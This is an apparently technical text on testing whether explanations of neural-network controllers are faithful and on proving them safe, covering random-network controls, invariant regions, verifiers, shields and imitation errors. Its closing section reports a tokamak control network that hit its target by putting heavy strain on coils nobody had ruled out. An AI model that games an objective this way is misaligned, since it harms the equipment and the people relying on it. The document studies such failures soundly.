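Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that an explanation is faithful or unfaithful, and then learns that it agrees with the known limit. Faithful explanations agree 90% of the time. (The other 10% are true accounts of controllers that break the limit.) If unfaithful explanations agree 60% of the time, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{faithful} \mid \text{agrees}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.6} = 0.60.$$

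The assessor's confidence has risen only from 50% to 60%. If unfaithful explanations agreed with the known limit just 10% of the time, the same calculation would give 90%. Agreement is therefore stronger evidence when an unfaithful explanation is less likely to produce it.

Some explanations could very easily agree with a known limit even if they were wrong. The brake engineer's account of the two-second network, for example, reflected her own idea of good design, so it would have agreed with the limit whatever the network did. The agreement should therefore leave the assessor's confidence in the account at 50%.

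Disagreement can be more informative than agreement. In the case with rates of 90% and 60%, an explanation that disagrees with the limit lowers the assessor's confidence from 50% to 20%, a much larger change than agreement produces. So a weak test is still worth running, as long as people don't treat a pass as strong evidence.

Testing more speeds adds less evidence than it seems to, because a smooth rule that agrees with the known limit at 20 m/s will almost certainly agree at 21 m/s as well. If a correct explanation agrees 90% of the time and a wrong one 60%, five independent agreements would raise an assessor's confidence from 50% to 88%. Five agreements at closely spaced speeds would raise it by less. An agreement adds evidence only if a wrong explanation that passed the earlier comparisons could still have failed this one.

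Research on language models shows that a test may barely separate good explanations from bad ones. Sparse autoencoders are programs that break a network's activations down into features that people hope to recognise as concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compares fully trained autoencoders with versions that had important parts fixed at random values or kept close to random.

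| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the network's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These are average scores, not pass rates, but the consequence is the same. An interpretability score of about 0.9 is very weak evidence that an autoencoder found real features. One of the partly random versions could still move some way from its random starting point, so it may have learned something useful. The comparison is therefore less damning than one with pure noise.

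### Three control runs

Engineers usually don't know how often wrong explanations agree with the known limit, but they can estimate it by running the whole procedure on controllers for which agreement would be a mistake and counting how often it occurs.

The easiest control to run is an untrained network. Work on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, made this control well known. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and redrew the maps. They also trained networks on shuffled labels. Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced nearly the same maps for the randomized network as for the trained one. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. The maps from plain gradients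 and GradCAM did change, so those methods passed.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that this result depends on the images. Guided Backpropagation passed too when the tasks were built so that only one object in the picture determined the label. An engineer should therefore run the control on her own plant and operating domain instead of relying on how a method performed elsewhere.

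In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) applied the control to reinforcement learning networks that played four video games. Most of the five methods they tested gave explanations that depended on the learned weights. The explanations from one method, Noise Sensitivity, changed little when they randomised the output layer, which has the greatest influence on the decision. This method measured changes in all the actions, and the problem largely disappeared when they measured changes only in the chosen action.

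Another test uncovered the most important pixels first and checked whether this quickly restored the network's preference for its original action. In one version of this test, random maps narrowly beat all the real ones in two of the games. Without the random maps for comparison, the scores of the real ones would have been hard to interpret.

For the braking vehicle, the engineer would fit formulas to, say, 20 networks with random weights. If the formulas still come out close to $d^*(v)$, the fitting procedure is supplying the physics. With $B$ untrained networks, she can calculate

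$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number that agree at least as well as the trained network}}{1 + B}.$$

If none of the 20 runs does as well, $p = 1/21$, just under 0.05. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends tests of this kind and notes that 20 runs are enough to get below 0.05. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found "responses" in the salmon's brain because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number.

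The same paper calls beating a random network a low bar. An untrained braking network may always brake or never brake, so even a poor method could tell it from a trained one. Failing this control is therefore much more informative than passing it.

A controller built to violate the limit is a harder control, because it can be well trained and still be wrong. The two-second network is one example, and a sound procedure should report both its early braking at low speeds and its late braking at high ones. To estimate how often the procedure wrongly reports agreement with the limit, the engineer could build 20 networks that break the limit in different ways and have a colleague explain them without knowing what is wrong with them. Any explanation that agrees with the limit is unfaithful, since a faithful one would show the violation. If 12 of the 20 explanations agree, the rate is 60%, and agreement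 is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. If two agree, the estimated rate is 10%, but with only 20 networks that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 32%.

Korznikov and colleagues used a similar control when they planted 3,200 known features in artificial data. In the more realistic version of the data, three of their four autoencoders recovered only 7–9% of the features, even though all four reproduced 71% of the variation, which might have been mistaken for success.

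The last control changes the plant, for example with a heavier load that reduces the vehicle's deceleration to 5 m/s² or a slower actuator that lengthens the delay to 0.8 s.

| Speed | Original limit | Deceleration 5 m/s² | Delay 0.8 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 13.3 m | 15 m | 16.3 m |
| 20 m/s | 43.3 m | 50 m | 49.3 m |
| 30 m/s | 90 m | 105 m | 99 m |

If the engineer successfully retrains the network for the heavier vehicle, the network's boundary at 20 m/s should move to about 50 m, and a faithful explanation should show the same shift. At that speed she could hardly tell the effect of weaker brakes from that of a longer delay, but at 30 m/s the two effects differ by 6 m.

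If she puts the old network in the heavier vehicle without retraining it, the limit moves to 50 m but the network's boundary stays at 44 m, because the network's only inputs are gap and speed. A faithful explanation must therefore still give 44 m, which is 6 m too late for the heavier vehicle. An explanation that gives 50 m fails this control because it repeats the physical limit instead of describing the network.

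Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, changed the plant in this way in the video game Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Researchers had claimed that trained networks learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall, and saliency maps highlighted the tunnel. When Atrey and colleagues moved the tunnel by reflecting the bricks, the highlighting didn't follow it. This undermines the maps as evidence for the claim. Finding out whether the network aims at tunnels would also require measuring where it sends the ball.

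Such tests were rare at the time. Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims about the behaviour of reinforcement-learning networks that were based on saliency maps, and only three came with further experimental evidence. They recommend that each claim state what the network has learned and what behaviour should result, so that an experiment can refute it.

### When the limit was already built in

Checking whether an explanation agrees with a known limit is circular to the extent that the two share a source. The limit can enter the system through the reward, the training data, the features or a safety filter, and the consequences are different for each.

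If the reward penalised every braking command later than $d^*(v)$, a network that brakes at $d^*(v)$ has learned what its trainers wanted. The engineer can still measure whether the network respects the limit, but their agreement is no longer independent evidence that the limit is right. Suppose the simulator, the reward and the limit all use a deceleration of 6 m/s² from the same data sheet, but the real brakes achieve only 5.5 m/s². The network, the explanation and the limit would all agree, yet at 30 m/s the vehicle would brake 6.8 m too late and hit the obstacle at 8.7 m/s. Only a brake test on the real vehicle would reveal the error.

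Training data can have the same effect. If the network imitated an older controller that calculated $d^*(v)$, every recording already reflected the limit.

Features are more troublesome, because they can make an explanation agree with the limit when the network doesn't. This happened to a lesser degree with the decision tree for the balanced pole, whose boundaries looked physical because Al-Tamari and Kadour had supplied the combination of angle and angular velocity. For the vehicle, suppose the engineer allows only rules of the form "brake at $d^*(v) + c$" and fits $c$ to the two-second network at speeds spread evenly up to 30 m/s. The best fit is $c = -2.5$ m. The network then appears to follow the laws of braking with a slight delay, although at 30 m/s it brakes 30 m late. The form $av + bv^2$ avoids this, because it can also express the two-second rule, with $a = 2$ and $b = 0$.

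A safety filter can replace the network's behaviour in the recordings. Suppose the two-second network has a filter that brakes a metre before the limit. Above about 17 m/s the filter always acts first, so a formula fitted to the vehicle's braking would be $d^*(v) + 1$. This formula would agree with the limit at all those speeds, but it would describe the filter. To explain the network, the engineer has to record its commands before they reach the filter. She also has to test it offline at shorter gaps, because the filter starts braking before the vehicle reaches them.

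She can deal with most of these problems by listing, before the comparison, every place where the limit or its constants entered the design. She can then refit the explanation without any inputs built from the limit. If the agreement disappears, it came from those inputs. Otherwise, she can next test the network without the filter and the vehicle with a different load.

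## Proving that the controller stays in a safe region

Instead of testing an explanation, engineers can prove something about the network itself, namely that the closed loop never leaves a certain set of states. Such a set, an invariant region, establishes safety if it meets three conditions:

1. It contains every state in which the plant may start.
2. It contains no forbidden state.
3. No permitted action leads out of it. For a finished controller, the only permitted action in each state is the one it chooses.

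Together, these conditions cover runs of any length, although the engineer has to examine only one step from each state.

### The vehicle between two decisions

The third condition requires more than comparing two boundaries. At 20 m/s, the substitute rule that passed the agreement check brakes when the gap is below 44.0 m, slightly before the limit of 43.3 m. Suppose the network follows that rule exactly and makes a decision every 0.1 s. At a gap of 44.1 m, it doesn't brake. By the next decision, the vehicle has travelled 2 m, so the gap is 42.1 m, less than the 43.3 m the vehicle needs to stop. It brakes fully but still hits the obstacle at about 3.8 m/s.

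For a proof, the region consists of the states with $d \ge d^*(v)$ at the moment of a decision. The vehicle leaves it by coasting whenever $d - 0.1v < d^*(v)$, so the network has to brake if

$$d < d^*(v) + 0.1v = 0.6v + \frac{v^2}{12}.$$

The rule is $0.60v + 0.080v^2$. Its first coefficient equals the brake delay plus one decision interval, as the proof requires, although it had looked like an overestimate of the delay. The second coefficient is too small, so braking under the rule starts $v^2/300$ metres too late at every speed.

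| Speed | Rule brakes below | Proof requires | Approaches that end in a collision | Worst impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 14.0 m | 14.3 m | 1 in 3 | 2 m/s |
| 20 m/s | 44.0 m | 45.3 m | 2 in 3 | 4 m/s |
| 30 m/s | 90.0 m | 93.0 m | all | 6 m/s |

(The fourth column assumes that the first decision below the rule's threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere in the interval.) An engineer could have added the 0.1 s to the limit before her agreement check, and the check would then have failed. But she could easily forget to add it, whereas she can't write down the third condition without saying how long an action lasts.

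### Lyapunov and barrier functions

Nobody can list the states in a region one by one, so engineers describe it with a function. A Lyapunov function $V$ is zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step:

$$V(g(x)) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x),$$

where $g$ is the closed loop's one-step map and $\kappa$ a number between 0 and 1. Since $V$ only falls, the loop cannot leave a set of the form $V(x) < \rho$.

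With a gain of 1.5, the parking vehicle halves its distance from the mark each time it overshoots, so that distance serves as $V$, with $\kappa = 0.5$. If a wall stands 1 m beyond the mark, the states within 1 m of the mark form an invariant region that contains no collisions. This proves that the states inside the region are safe, but does not determine whether states outside it are safe. From 3 m away, the vehicle would overshoot by 1.5 m and hit the wall, but from 1.8 m away, it would overshoot by only 0.9 m and avoid the wall.

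A Lyapunov function also proves that the loop settles, which safety doesn't require. A barrier function $h$ drops that demand. It is negative in every forbidden state, the region is the set where $h \ge 0$, and the closed loop has to satisfy

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

for some positive $\alpha$. The value of $h$ may fall, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative. For a braking vehicle with continuous control and no brake delay, $h = d - v^2/(2b)$ works, and the condition becomes a minimum deceleration of $b(1 - \alpha h/v)$. At 20 m/s and 43.3 m, $h$ is 10 m. With $\alpha = 1$ per second, the controller must then brake at 3 m/s² or more, rising to the full 6 m/s² at $h = 0$. A network that coasts at 43.3 m fails this test even though, without a delay, it could still stop in 33.3 m. A larger $\alpha$ would let it wait longer. A failed condition can therefore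 mean a badly chosen function as well as a dangerous controller.

### How a verifier covers every state

Network verifiers test such conditions for all states at once. Li and colleagues explain how to do this with α,β-CROWN. The program takes a function $F$ and a box of states and tries to prove that $F(x) > 0$ throughout the box. It first searches for a counterexample. If it finds none, it computes a guaranteed lower bound on $F$. If that bound isn't positive, it splits the box and tries again on the parts.

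A small example is the margin of the substitute rule over the stopping limit, $0.10v - v^2/300$. Between 10 and 20 m/s, the first term is at least 1.0 and the second at most 1.33, so the crudest lower bound on the margin is −0.33 m, which is inconclusive. If the range is split at 15 m/s, the same reasoning gives a margin of at least 0.25 m in the lower half and 0.17 m in the upper half, which proves that the margin is positive throughout the range. The program uses much tighter bounds than these and can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. If it runs out of time, it returns "unknown", which neither proves that the controller is safe nor shows that it fails.

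Invariant regions are usually curved, but the verifier accepts only boxes. Requiring $V$ to decrease everywhere in a box around the region would often reject a valid function, so Li and colleagues rewrite the condition. Each state in the box must either satisfy $V(x) \ge \rho$, which puts it outside the region, or lead to a next state that is still in the box and has a lower value of $V$.

The function $V$ can be a network trained together with the controller. Mistakes in that training can make a proof harder to find, but they don't invalidate it, because the verifier checks the finished function. Li and colleagues report that, in a simulated quadrotor task, a model trained using the verifier's bounds was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

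### VerSAILLE

Finding a suitable function for a new network is often the hardest part. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), avoid it by reusing a region that control engineers have already proved safe. Their method, VerSAILLE, begins with a control envelope, which lists the actions that are safe in each state and leaves the choice among them open. Engineers prove the envelope safe in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for programs that make decisions at intervals while a physical system moves continuously in between. That proof contains an invariant region. A tool called ModelPlex then turns the envelope into a formula that relates measurements to permitted actions, and one condition remains for the network:

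$$\text{state in the invariant region} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the network's output is permitted}.$$

The verifier has to check this condition for every state, but it doesn't have to simulate the plant, because the envelope's proof already covers the physics. If no state violates the condition, a theorem by Teuber and colleagues extends the envelope's guarantee to the network for unlimited time.

Their running example is a car that follows another car moving at constant speed. With $p$ for the distance, $v$ for the relative velocity (negative while the gap closes) and $B$ for the strongest braking, the invariant region is $p > 0$ and $p \ge v^2/(2B)$. Full braking is always permitted. Coasting is permitted only if

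$$p + Tv > \frac{v^2}{2B},$$

where $T = 0.1$ s is the longest time between decisions. Apart from the brake delay, this is the condition that the substitute rule broke.

The condition the network must satisfy contains curves such as $v^2$, but most fast verifiers accept only straight boundaries, so Teuber and colleagues enclose each curve between straight lines and check the simplified condition with an existing verifier. Their networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so each network is exactly linear within small regions. Wherever the verifier reports a possible violation, a second program checks the original condition on that region, which removes false alarms without missing real violations.

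The larger of two cruise-control networks chose unsafe actions for about 3% of its inputs. One crash began with a bad decision near a distance of 5 and a closing speed of 25, in a benchmark where the maximum braking deceleration $B$ is 100. Full braking needed a distance of 3.1, but one more interval of coasting would have left only 2.5. Teuber and colleagues retrained the network twice, starting about 13% of the training runs inside the unsafe regions. They could then prove it safe except at distances below 0.08, where they suggest an emergency brake as a backup.

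### Near-collisions in the air

Teuber and colleagues' main case study is a set of networks for ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing. The networks advise a pilot to climb or descend to avoid near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically. Each network has 270 ReLU units. The researchers used an envelope that others had already proved safe, and analysed encounters with an aircraft in level flight separately for each previous piece of advice.

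| Previous advice | Result | Unsafe regions found | First one found after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | – | – |
| Do not descend | Safe | – | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 49,428 | 2 min |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 34,658 | 5 min |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5,360 | 58 min |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 11,323 | 22 min |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5,259 | 83 min |
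| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 7,846 | 32 min |

In one counterexample, the pilot has been told to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more. The network then advises a descent at 1,500 ft/min or more, which leads to a near-collision six seconds later. The numbers of regions don't measure how often such encounters would occur, because a region can be tiny and some states are much rarer than others.

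The two "safe" results also cover less than they appear to. The analysis ignored the output "clear of conflict", so it did not test whether the networks fail to warn when they should. For aircraft that are themselves climbing or descending, a partial search found counterexamples after "do not climb" and "do not descend" too.

A third study shows that simulation can miss unsafe behavior. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer a Zeppelin around obstacles in gusty wind, and it flew 30,000 simulated time steps without a crash. The verifier then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The simulator had drawn gusts at random, so the dangerous sequences almost never occurred. An operator might accept a failure that requires such rare weather, but she would need an estimate of its probability, and the simulation had not revealed that the failure was possible.

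### Bounding whole trajectories

Spacecraft guidance often has no predefined safe envelope, and the requirement may apply to a single event rather than to all future time. In *Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods*, Evans and Armellin (2026) insert the trained network into the equations of motion and approximate the resulting trajectories by polynomials in the starting state. They then bound the polynomials over a whole set of starting states, splitting the set wherever the approximation is too inaccurate.

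In the first test, a network had to bring a spacecraft to a target from starting positions that varied by up to 55 m in one direction and 150 m in the other. Evans and Armellin set tolerances of 5 m and 0.01 m/s and combined them in a single score. The score includes a factor of one half, so a miss of 7.1 m would pass if the speed were exactly right. Thirty of the 35 subdomains met the requirement, and they made up 92.2% of the starting region. The other five lay towards its edge, so an operator could use the map of subdomains to decide when to rely on the network.

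The second network steered a spacecraft from Earth to Mars, where it had to arrive with a relative speed at most 10% above the highest optimal value, 296.25 m/s. Much of the starting region failed. Evans and Armellin say that even an infinitesimal deviation in some directions puts the spacecraft into an unsafe subdomain, and argue that the controller may be inadequate. The point about tiny deviations is weaker than it sounds, because they label a whole subdomain unsafe if the upper bound on its arrival speed exceeds the limit. A spacecraft starting at its edge might still arrive slowly enough.

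Their method assesses whether the controller stays in a safe region but doesn't prove it. They estimate the error of each polynomial by fitting a curve to the sizes of its terms and extrapolating to the next order, which usually works but doesn't guarantee a bound. The method also needs smooth networks, so they used sine functions instead of the ReLU units found in most networks.

### Repairing a controller that fails

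A counterexample shows where the loop fails, but the mistake may have come earlier. At a gap of 42.1 m and 20 m/s, no action can save the braking vehicle, so a repair has to change the decision at 44.1 m. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) automates this reasoning for controllers that divide the state space into boxes, called cells, and apply one fixed action in each.

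Their program, ReachECO, computes all the states the loop might reach, including those between decisions. When some of them lead to a forbidden state, it looks for another action there. If none helps, it goes back one decision and looks for an action that can keep the plant safe for one step longer. It repeats this until it finds such an action or arrives back at the start. Two repairs may require different actions in the same cell, so a solver then combines the changes, and the program verifies the result again. The controller stays the same outside the changed cells.

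In cruise control, the repair made all five test controllers provably safe for unlimited time. When Kresse and colleagues supplied the set of states from which a collision is unavoidable, the repair took about 2 seconds and changed 8% of the cells on average. Retraining on counterexamples took 25 seconds and changed 97%. When they specified only what counts as a collision, and allowed full braking as the only new action, the repair took 19 seconds and changed 13%. The average reward also rose, from 2,434 to 3,861.

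The result for a steering task called Car2D is harder to interpret. The original controller had no unsafe run in 1,000 simulations, but the program could not certify it and found a possible violation after three steps. Changing 39 cells allowed the program to prove the controller safe. The simulated runs almost never visited several of the repaired regions, and Kresse and colleagues acknowledge that the violation may have been a rare real failure or an artefact of overestimating the reachable states. If it was an artefact, the repair changed a controller that was already safe, but changing only 39 cells to obtain a proof is reasonable.

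### Shields and how to explain them

When nobody can prove that a network always chooses a permitted action, engineers can add a shield, which blocks unsafe actions before they reach the plant. For the braking vehicle, the shield would block coasting whenever $d - 0.1v < d^*(v)$, where the $0.1v$ term allows for the decision interval, as the network must also do. The safety filter described earlier, which takes control one metre before the limit, works if it monitors the gap continuously. If it also acts only every 0.1 s, one metre is not enough above 10 m/s.

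In Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the proposal is to explain the shield and leave the network opaque. Shields are usually enormous tables of states and permitted actions, so they need explaining too. Rieder and colleagues start from a model of the plant with a finite number of states and actions. For each action, they calculate the risk of a safety violation if the safest available actions follow it, then sort the states into four categories. At 20 m/s, the braking vehicle's would be:

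| Category | Meaning | Gap at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Every action has an acceptable risk | 45.3 m or more |
| Critical | Only some actions do | 43.3 to 45.3 m |
| Dangerous | No action does, but nothing has happened yet | Below 43.3 m |
| Unsafe | The violation has occurred | No gap, still moving |

One decision tree shows which category the current state belongs to, a second shows which actions the shield permits there, and a third shows what could follow a blocked action. For the vehicle at 44.1 m, the third tree would be short because coasting leads to 42.1 m, where even full braking ends in a collision.

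In dangerous states, their shield permits the action with the lowest risk. This rule is useless for the vehicle, because a collision is certain whatever it does, so all actions have the same risk. Braking would still soften the impact, so a designer should choose it as a fixed fallback, an option that Rieder and colleagues mention.

The trees are much smaller than the tables. For a three-lane motorway with variable speed, the shield had 232,216 entries. The first tree had 57 nodes and the second about 45 on average, while a single tree covering both parts needed 555. In the simplest motorway case, a single tree had only seven nodes, so splitting the explanation helped little. The sizes also depend on useful inputs that people supplied, such as the distance to the nearest vehicle. Rieder and colleagues have not yet tested whether users understand the trees.

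The first two trees reproduce the shield's categories and permissions exactly, which is possible because the shield is a finite table. They therefore avoid the doubt about faithfulness that affects most substitutes for networks. A safety driver can learn from the trees what the vehicle will never be allowed to do, but not why the network brakes at 60 m on one approach and 90 m on another. Knowing these limits may be enough for a driver deciding whether to trust the vehicle near an obstacle, but a designer who wants to improve the network still needs an explanation of the network.

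### What the proofs depend on

All these guarantees apply to a model of the plant. The cruise-control proof assumes that the car in front keeps a constant speed, so it no longer applies once that car brakes. A shield also relies on a model, and Rieder and colleagues compute their shield from a simplified model that keeps only what matters for safety. How much real plants differ from their models is a separate, empirical question.

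Engineers can include disturbances in a proof, but only up to a stated bound. Li and colleagues give a version of the Lyapunov condition in which a disturbance may raise $V$ by at most $\nu$ per step, and the region $V < \rho$ remains invariant if $\nu \le \kappa\rho$. For the parking vehicle, with $\kappa = 0.5$ and a region of 1 m, the proof holds for pushes of up to 0.5 m each second. A push of 0.6 m at the edge could move the vehicle to 1.1 m, past the wall. A higher bound covers larger disturbances, but engineers can prove fewer controllers safe under it.

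Network size is the most obvious practical limit. The largest networks that Teuber and colleagues had verified were the collision-avoidance networks, with 270 units, and each unsafe case took about four to five and a half hours. In the worst case, each added unit doubles the work. Other verifiers handle networks with hundreds of thousands of units, but only for tiny parts of the input space. Having many inputs is also a problem, since splitting the range of each of 20 inputs in half produces about a million boxes. Kresse and colleagues name higher-dimensional plants as the most important challenge for their repairs. The robot-arm models described earlier are far beyond what any of these methods can handle, though a shield could still guard such an arm if engineers can separately measure the few quantities that matter for safety.

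The specification can also be too weak. The motorway shield enforces a distance of 20 m at speeds of up to 29 m/s, and a car at that top speed covers 20 m in 0.7 s. If the car in front braked as hard as it could, and the car behind had the same brakes but took one second to respond, the car behind would need a gap of 29 m to avoid a collision. With a gap of 20 m, the cars would collide even though the shield had met its specification.

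## What agreement with a limit leaves open about safety

The motorway shield could let two cars collide even though it met its specification. An agreement check is weaker evidence than a proof, so it rules out fewer failures. The check may be flawed because someone built the agreement in or used a limit that is wrong for the plant. Even if the limit is right and the comparison is independent, a vehicle that passes the check can still hit the obstacle.

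### A narrow error along the boundary

Suppose a substitute and the braking network make the same decision in 99.5% of states with speeds of 0 to 40 m/s and gaps of 0 to 200 m. On a plot of speed against gap, the full range is a rectangle with an area of 40 × 200 = 8,000, so the states where they disagree have an area of 40. Those states could fill a strip 2 m wide along the whole boundary from 10 to 30 m/s. If the substitute brakes exactly at $d^*(v)$ and the network brakes 2 m later, every approach in that speed range ends in a collision at $\sqrt{2 \times 6 \times 2} = 4.9$ m/s.

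Random tests can easily miss the strip. If the engineer tries 200 random states, there is a 37% chance that none falls inside it. With 1,000 states, the chance is below 1%. Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang (2021), in *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability*, give the general formula. If a share $F$ of all states lies outside the region with the worst errors, $N$ independent tests all miss that region with probability $F^N$. More inputs make the problem much harder. A fault that covers a tenth of the range of each of six inputs occupies a millionth of the states, so finding it with 95% probability takes about three million random tests. Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang recommend using an optimisation program to search for the largest error instead.

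For the braking network, the engineer can repeat the halving search from the agreement check, which is precise enough to make a 2 m error obvious. When a controller has many inputs, she can search outwards from the states where the explanation places the boundary.

### A plant that differs from the model

Now suppose the network brakes at 44 m from 20 m/s, exactly as its explanation states, but the road is so wet that the brakes manage only 3 m/s². The vehicle covers 10 m during the delay and has 34 m left for braking, so it hits the obstacle at

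$$\sqrt{20^2 - 2 \times 3 \times 34} = 14 \text{ m/s}.$$

The explanation is still true and still agrees with the limit for a dry road, but on this road the limit at 20 m/s is 76.7 m. The rule $0.60v + 0.080v^2$ would be too late at any speed above 1.2 m/s.

The engineer can anticipate this by calculating how much the limit changes with each constant. At 30 m/s, 0.1 m/s² less deceleration adds 1.3 m to the stopping distance, and 0.1 s more delay adds 3 m. Her rule has no margin at that speed, so either change would make the vehicle brake too late. She could use the limit for the worst road in the operating domain, but unless the vehicle could measure the grip, it would then brake 32.7 m earlier at 20 m/s even on dry days.

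Xu and Tran (2025), in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, studied a similar mismatch with a real pendulum on a cart. They trained two controllers with the same network design, reward and algorithm, but in different simulators. One simulator used a detailed model of their laboratory apparatus, and the other used a linear model that left out friction and some of the rotational energy. Each controller learned to balance the pendulum in its own simulator.

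When Xu and Tran ran the controller from the linear model on the laboratory model, its path looked much as it had before, but the cart moved slightly too far from the centre of the track. The difference was clearer over many starting states. They counted a 40-second run as a success if the cart stayed within 0.2 m of the centre throughout and the pendulum was within 0.05 radians of upright during the last second.

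| Trained on | Tested on | Successes from 80,979 starts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Linear model | 26,583 (33%) |
| Linear model | Laboratory model | 16,318 (20%) |
| Laboratory model | Laboratory model | 46,178 (57%) |

Xu and Tran sampled around starts that had already succeeded, so these percentages aren't shares of all possible starting states. This sampling may have favoured whichever controller had more successes at the beginning.

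Xu and Tran also ran each controller five times on the real apparatus. The controller from the linear model failed in three runs, and in the other two the cart shook continually. The controller from the laboratory model kept the pendulum upright even when they tapped it up to about 14 degrees off balance. If the controllers were equally good, the chance that all three failures would come from the linear-model controller would be about one in 12. If we also count the two shaky runs as failures, the chance drops to one in 252. The difference is probably real, but they compared only one controller of each kind, so luck in training may have contributed.

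The researchers suspect that the main cause was the missing friction on the cart. In their analysis of 12 parameters, friction ranked fifth in its effect on the controller trained on the linear model and ninth in its effect on the other controller. Their explanation is plausible but not conclusive, because a motor constant ranked second for the controller that failed. They could have tested it directly by adding only friction to the linear model and retraining the controller.

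An agreement check could have missed the problem if an engineer had derived the limit from the same linear model. She needs some measurements from the real machine, including some taken under the conditions where the model is least accurate.

### Small errors that feed back

A network can imitate a good controller closely and still make the system unstable. For example, the plant $\dot x = x + u$ drifts away from its target at zero unless something pushes it back. An expert uses $u = -2x$, which gives $\dot x = -x$, so the state returns to zero. Suppose a network copies the expert with an error of $0.01\sin(200x)$. The error never exceeds 0.01, but very close to zero it is almost equal to $2x$, so the closed loop becomes $\dot x \approx x$ and the target is unstable.

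In this example the damage is small, because the state settles only 0.0095 from the target. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues proved more generally that if the largest error anywhere in a region is small enough, a loop that starts close to the target ends up within a distance of it proportional to that error. The danger is that the error could be larger somewhere nobody tested.

Researchers trained networks to imitate optimal control of a simulated fluid-like system with 64 states and two actions. They measured each network's accuracy at 66,060 test points, then ran it from 100 starting states at the edge of the training region. More accurate networks were stable more often, but some very accurate ones still failed. In one run, the system followed the optimal path closely for about 15 time units before becoming unstable.

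Their remedy was to add a network to a linear quadratic regulator instead of letting the network do everything. With the target at zero, and leaving out the limits on the action, the controller is

$$u = -Kx + N(x) - N(0),$$

where $K$ is the regulator's gain and $N$ the network. Subtracting $N(0)$ ensures that the controller doesn't push the plant away once it reaches the target. All the controllers of this design stabilised the system from all 100 starts, even those with poor test accuracy.

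This first design improved stability without guaranteeing it. Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang (2022), in *Neural Network Optimal Feedback Control with Guaranteed Local Stability*, also subtracted the network's slope at the target:

$$u = -Kx + N(x) - N(0) - N'(0)\,x.$$

With $K = 2$ and $N(x) = 0.01\sin(200x)$, the last term is $-2x$. It cancels the network's unwanted contribution near zero, so the controller behaves like the expert there. Stability near the target then follows from the design, no matter how badly the network was trained.

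The guarantee is only local and doesn't give the size of the stable region. Failures can begin far from the target. In the same 2022 paper, a standard network flew a simulated aircraft close to the optimal path, then suddenly lost stability and settled in the wrong state. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues still relied on simulations to assess behaviour over a larger region.

Substitutes have the same difficulty, because fitting a tree or formula to recordings of a network is a form of imitation. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that for some plants, a smooth, deterministic imitator that learns only from recordings makes larger errors in operation than on the recordings, by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the run. This growth can occur even if the plant is stable without any controller.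 For example, an error that grows by 10% per step increases from 1 cm to about 1.2 m after 50 steps.

The proof uses two possible plants, each with its own expert. Each expert stabilises its own plant but would destabilise the other, and the recordings aren't enough to tell which plant the imitator will control. An imitator that does nothing would leave both plants stable but would copy either expert badly. An imitator that copies the expert well will destabilise one of the plants.

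This is a worst case, so it doesn't mean that imitation usually fails. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that ordinary imitation works if the expert stabilises the plant and the recordings cover a wide enough range of states. That supports Al-Tamari and Kadour's decision to add noise while recording their teacher. The worst-case result doesn't apply to VIPER, because VIPER doesn't learn from recordings alone.

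### Limits that nobody checked

A controller can respect the limit in the agreement check by breaking another one. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case at TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne, drawing on a 2023 interview with Martin Riedmiller, a lead researcher on the project. The team used reinforcement learning to train a network to control the plasma through the machine's magnetic coils. The network held the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists had thought impossible. But it did so using coils meant for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine.

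The physicists asked the team not to use that strategy again because they feared it would eventually break something. The team then removed those coils from the network's control and retrained it successfully. Dharna and colleagues don't name the coils or give a figure for the strain. It is also unclear how their account fits with *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), which describes the controller in the published work as commanding all 19 magnetic control coils.

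The controller would have passed a check of the plasma's position against its limit. The physicists objected because they knew about the coils, and nobody had included that knowledge in the reward.

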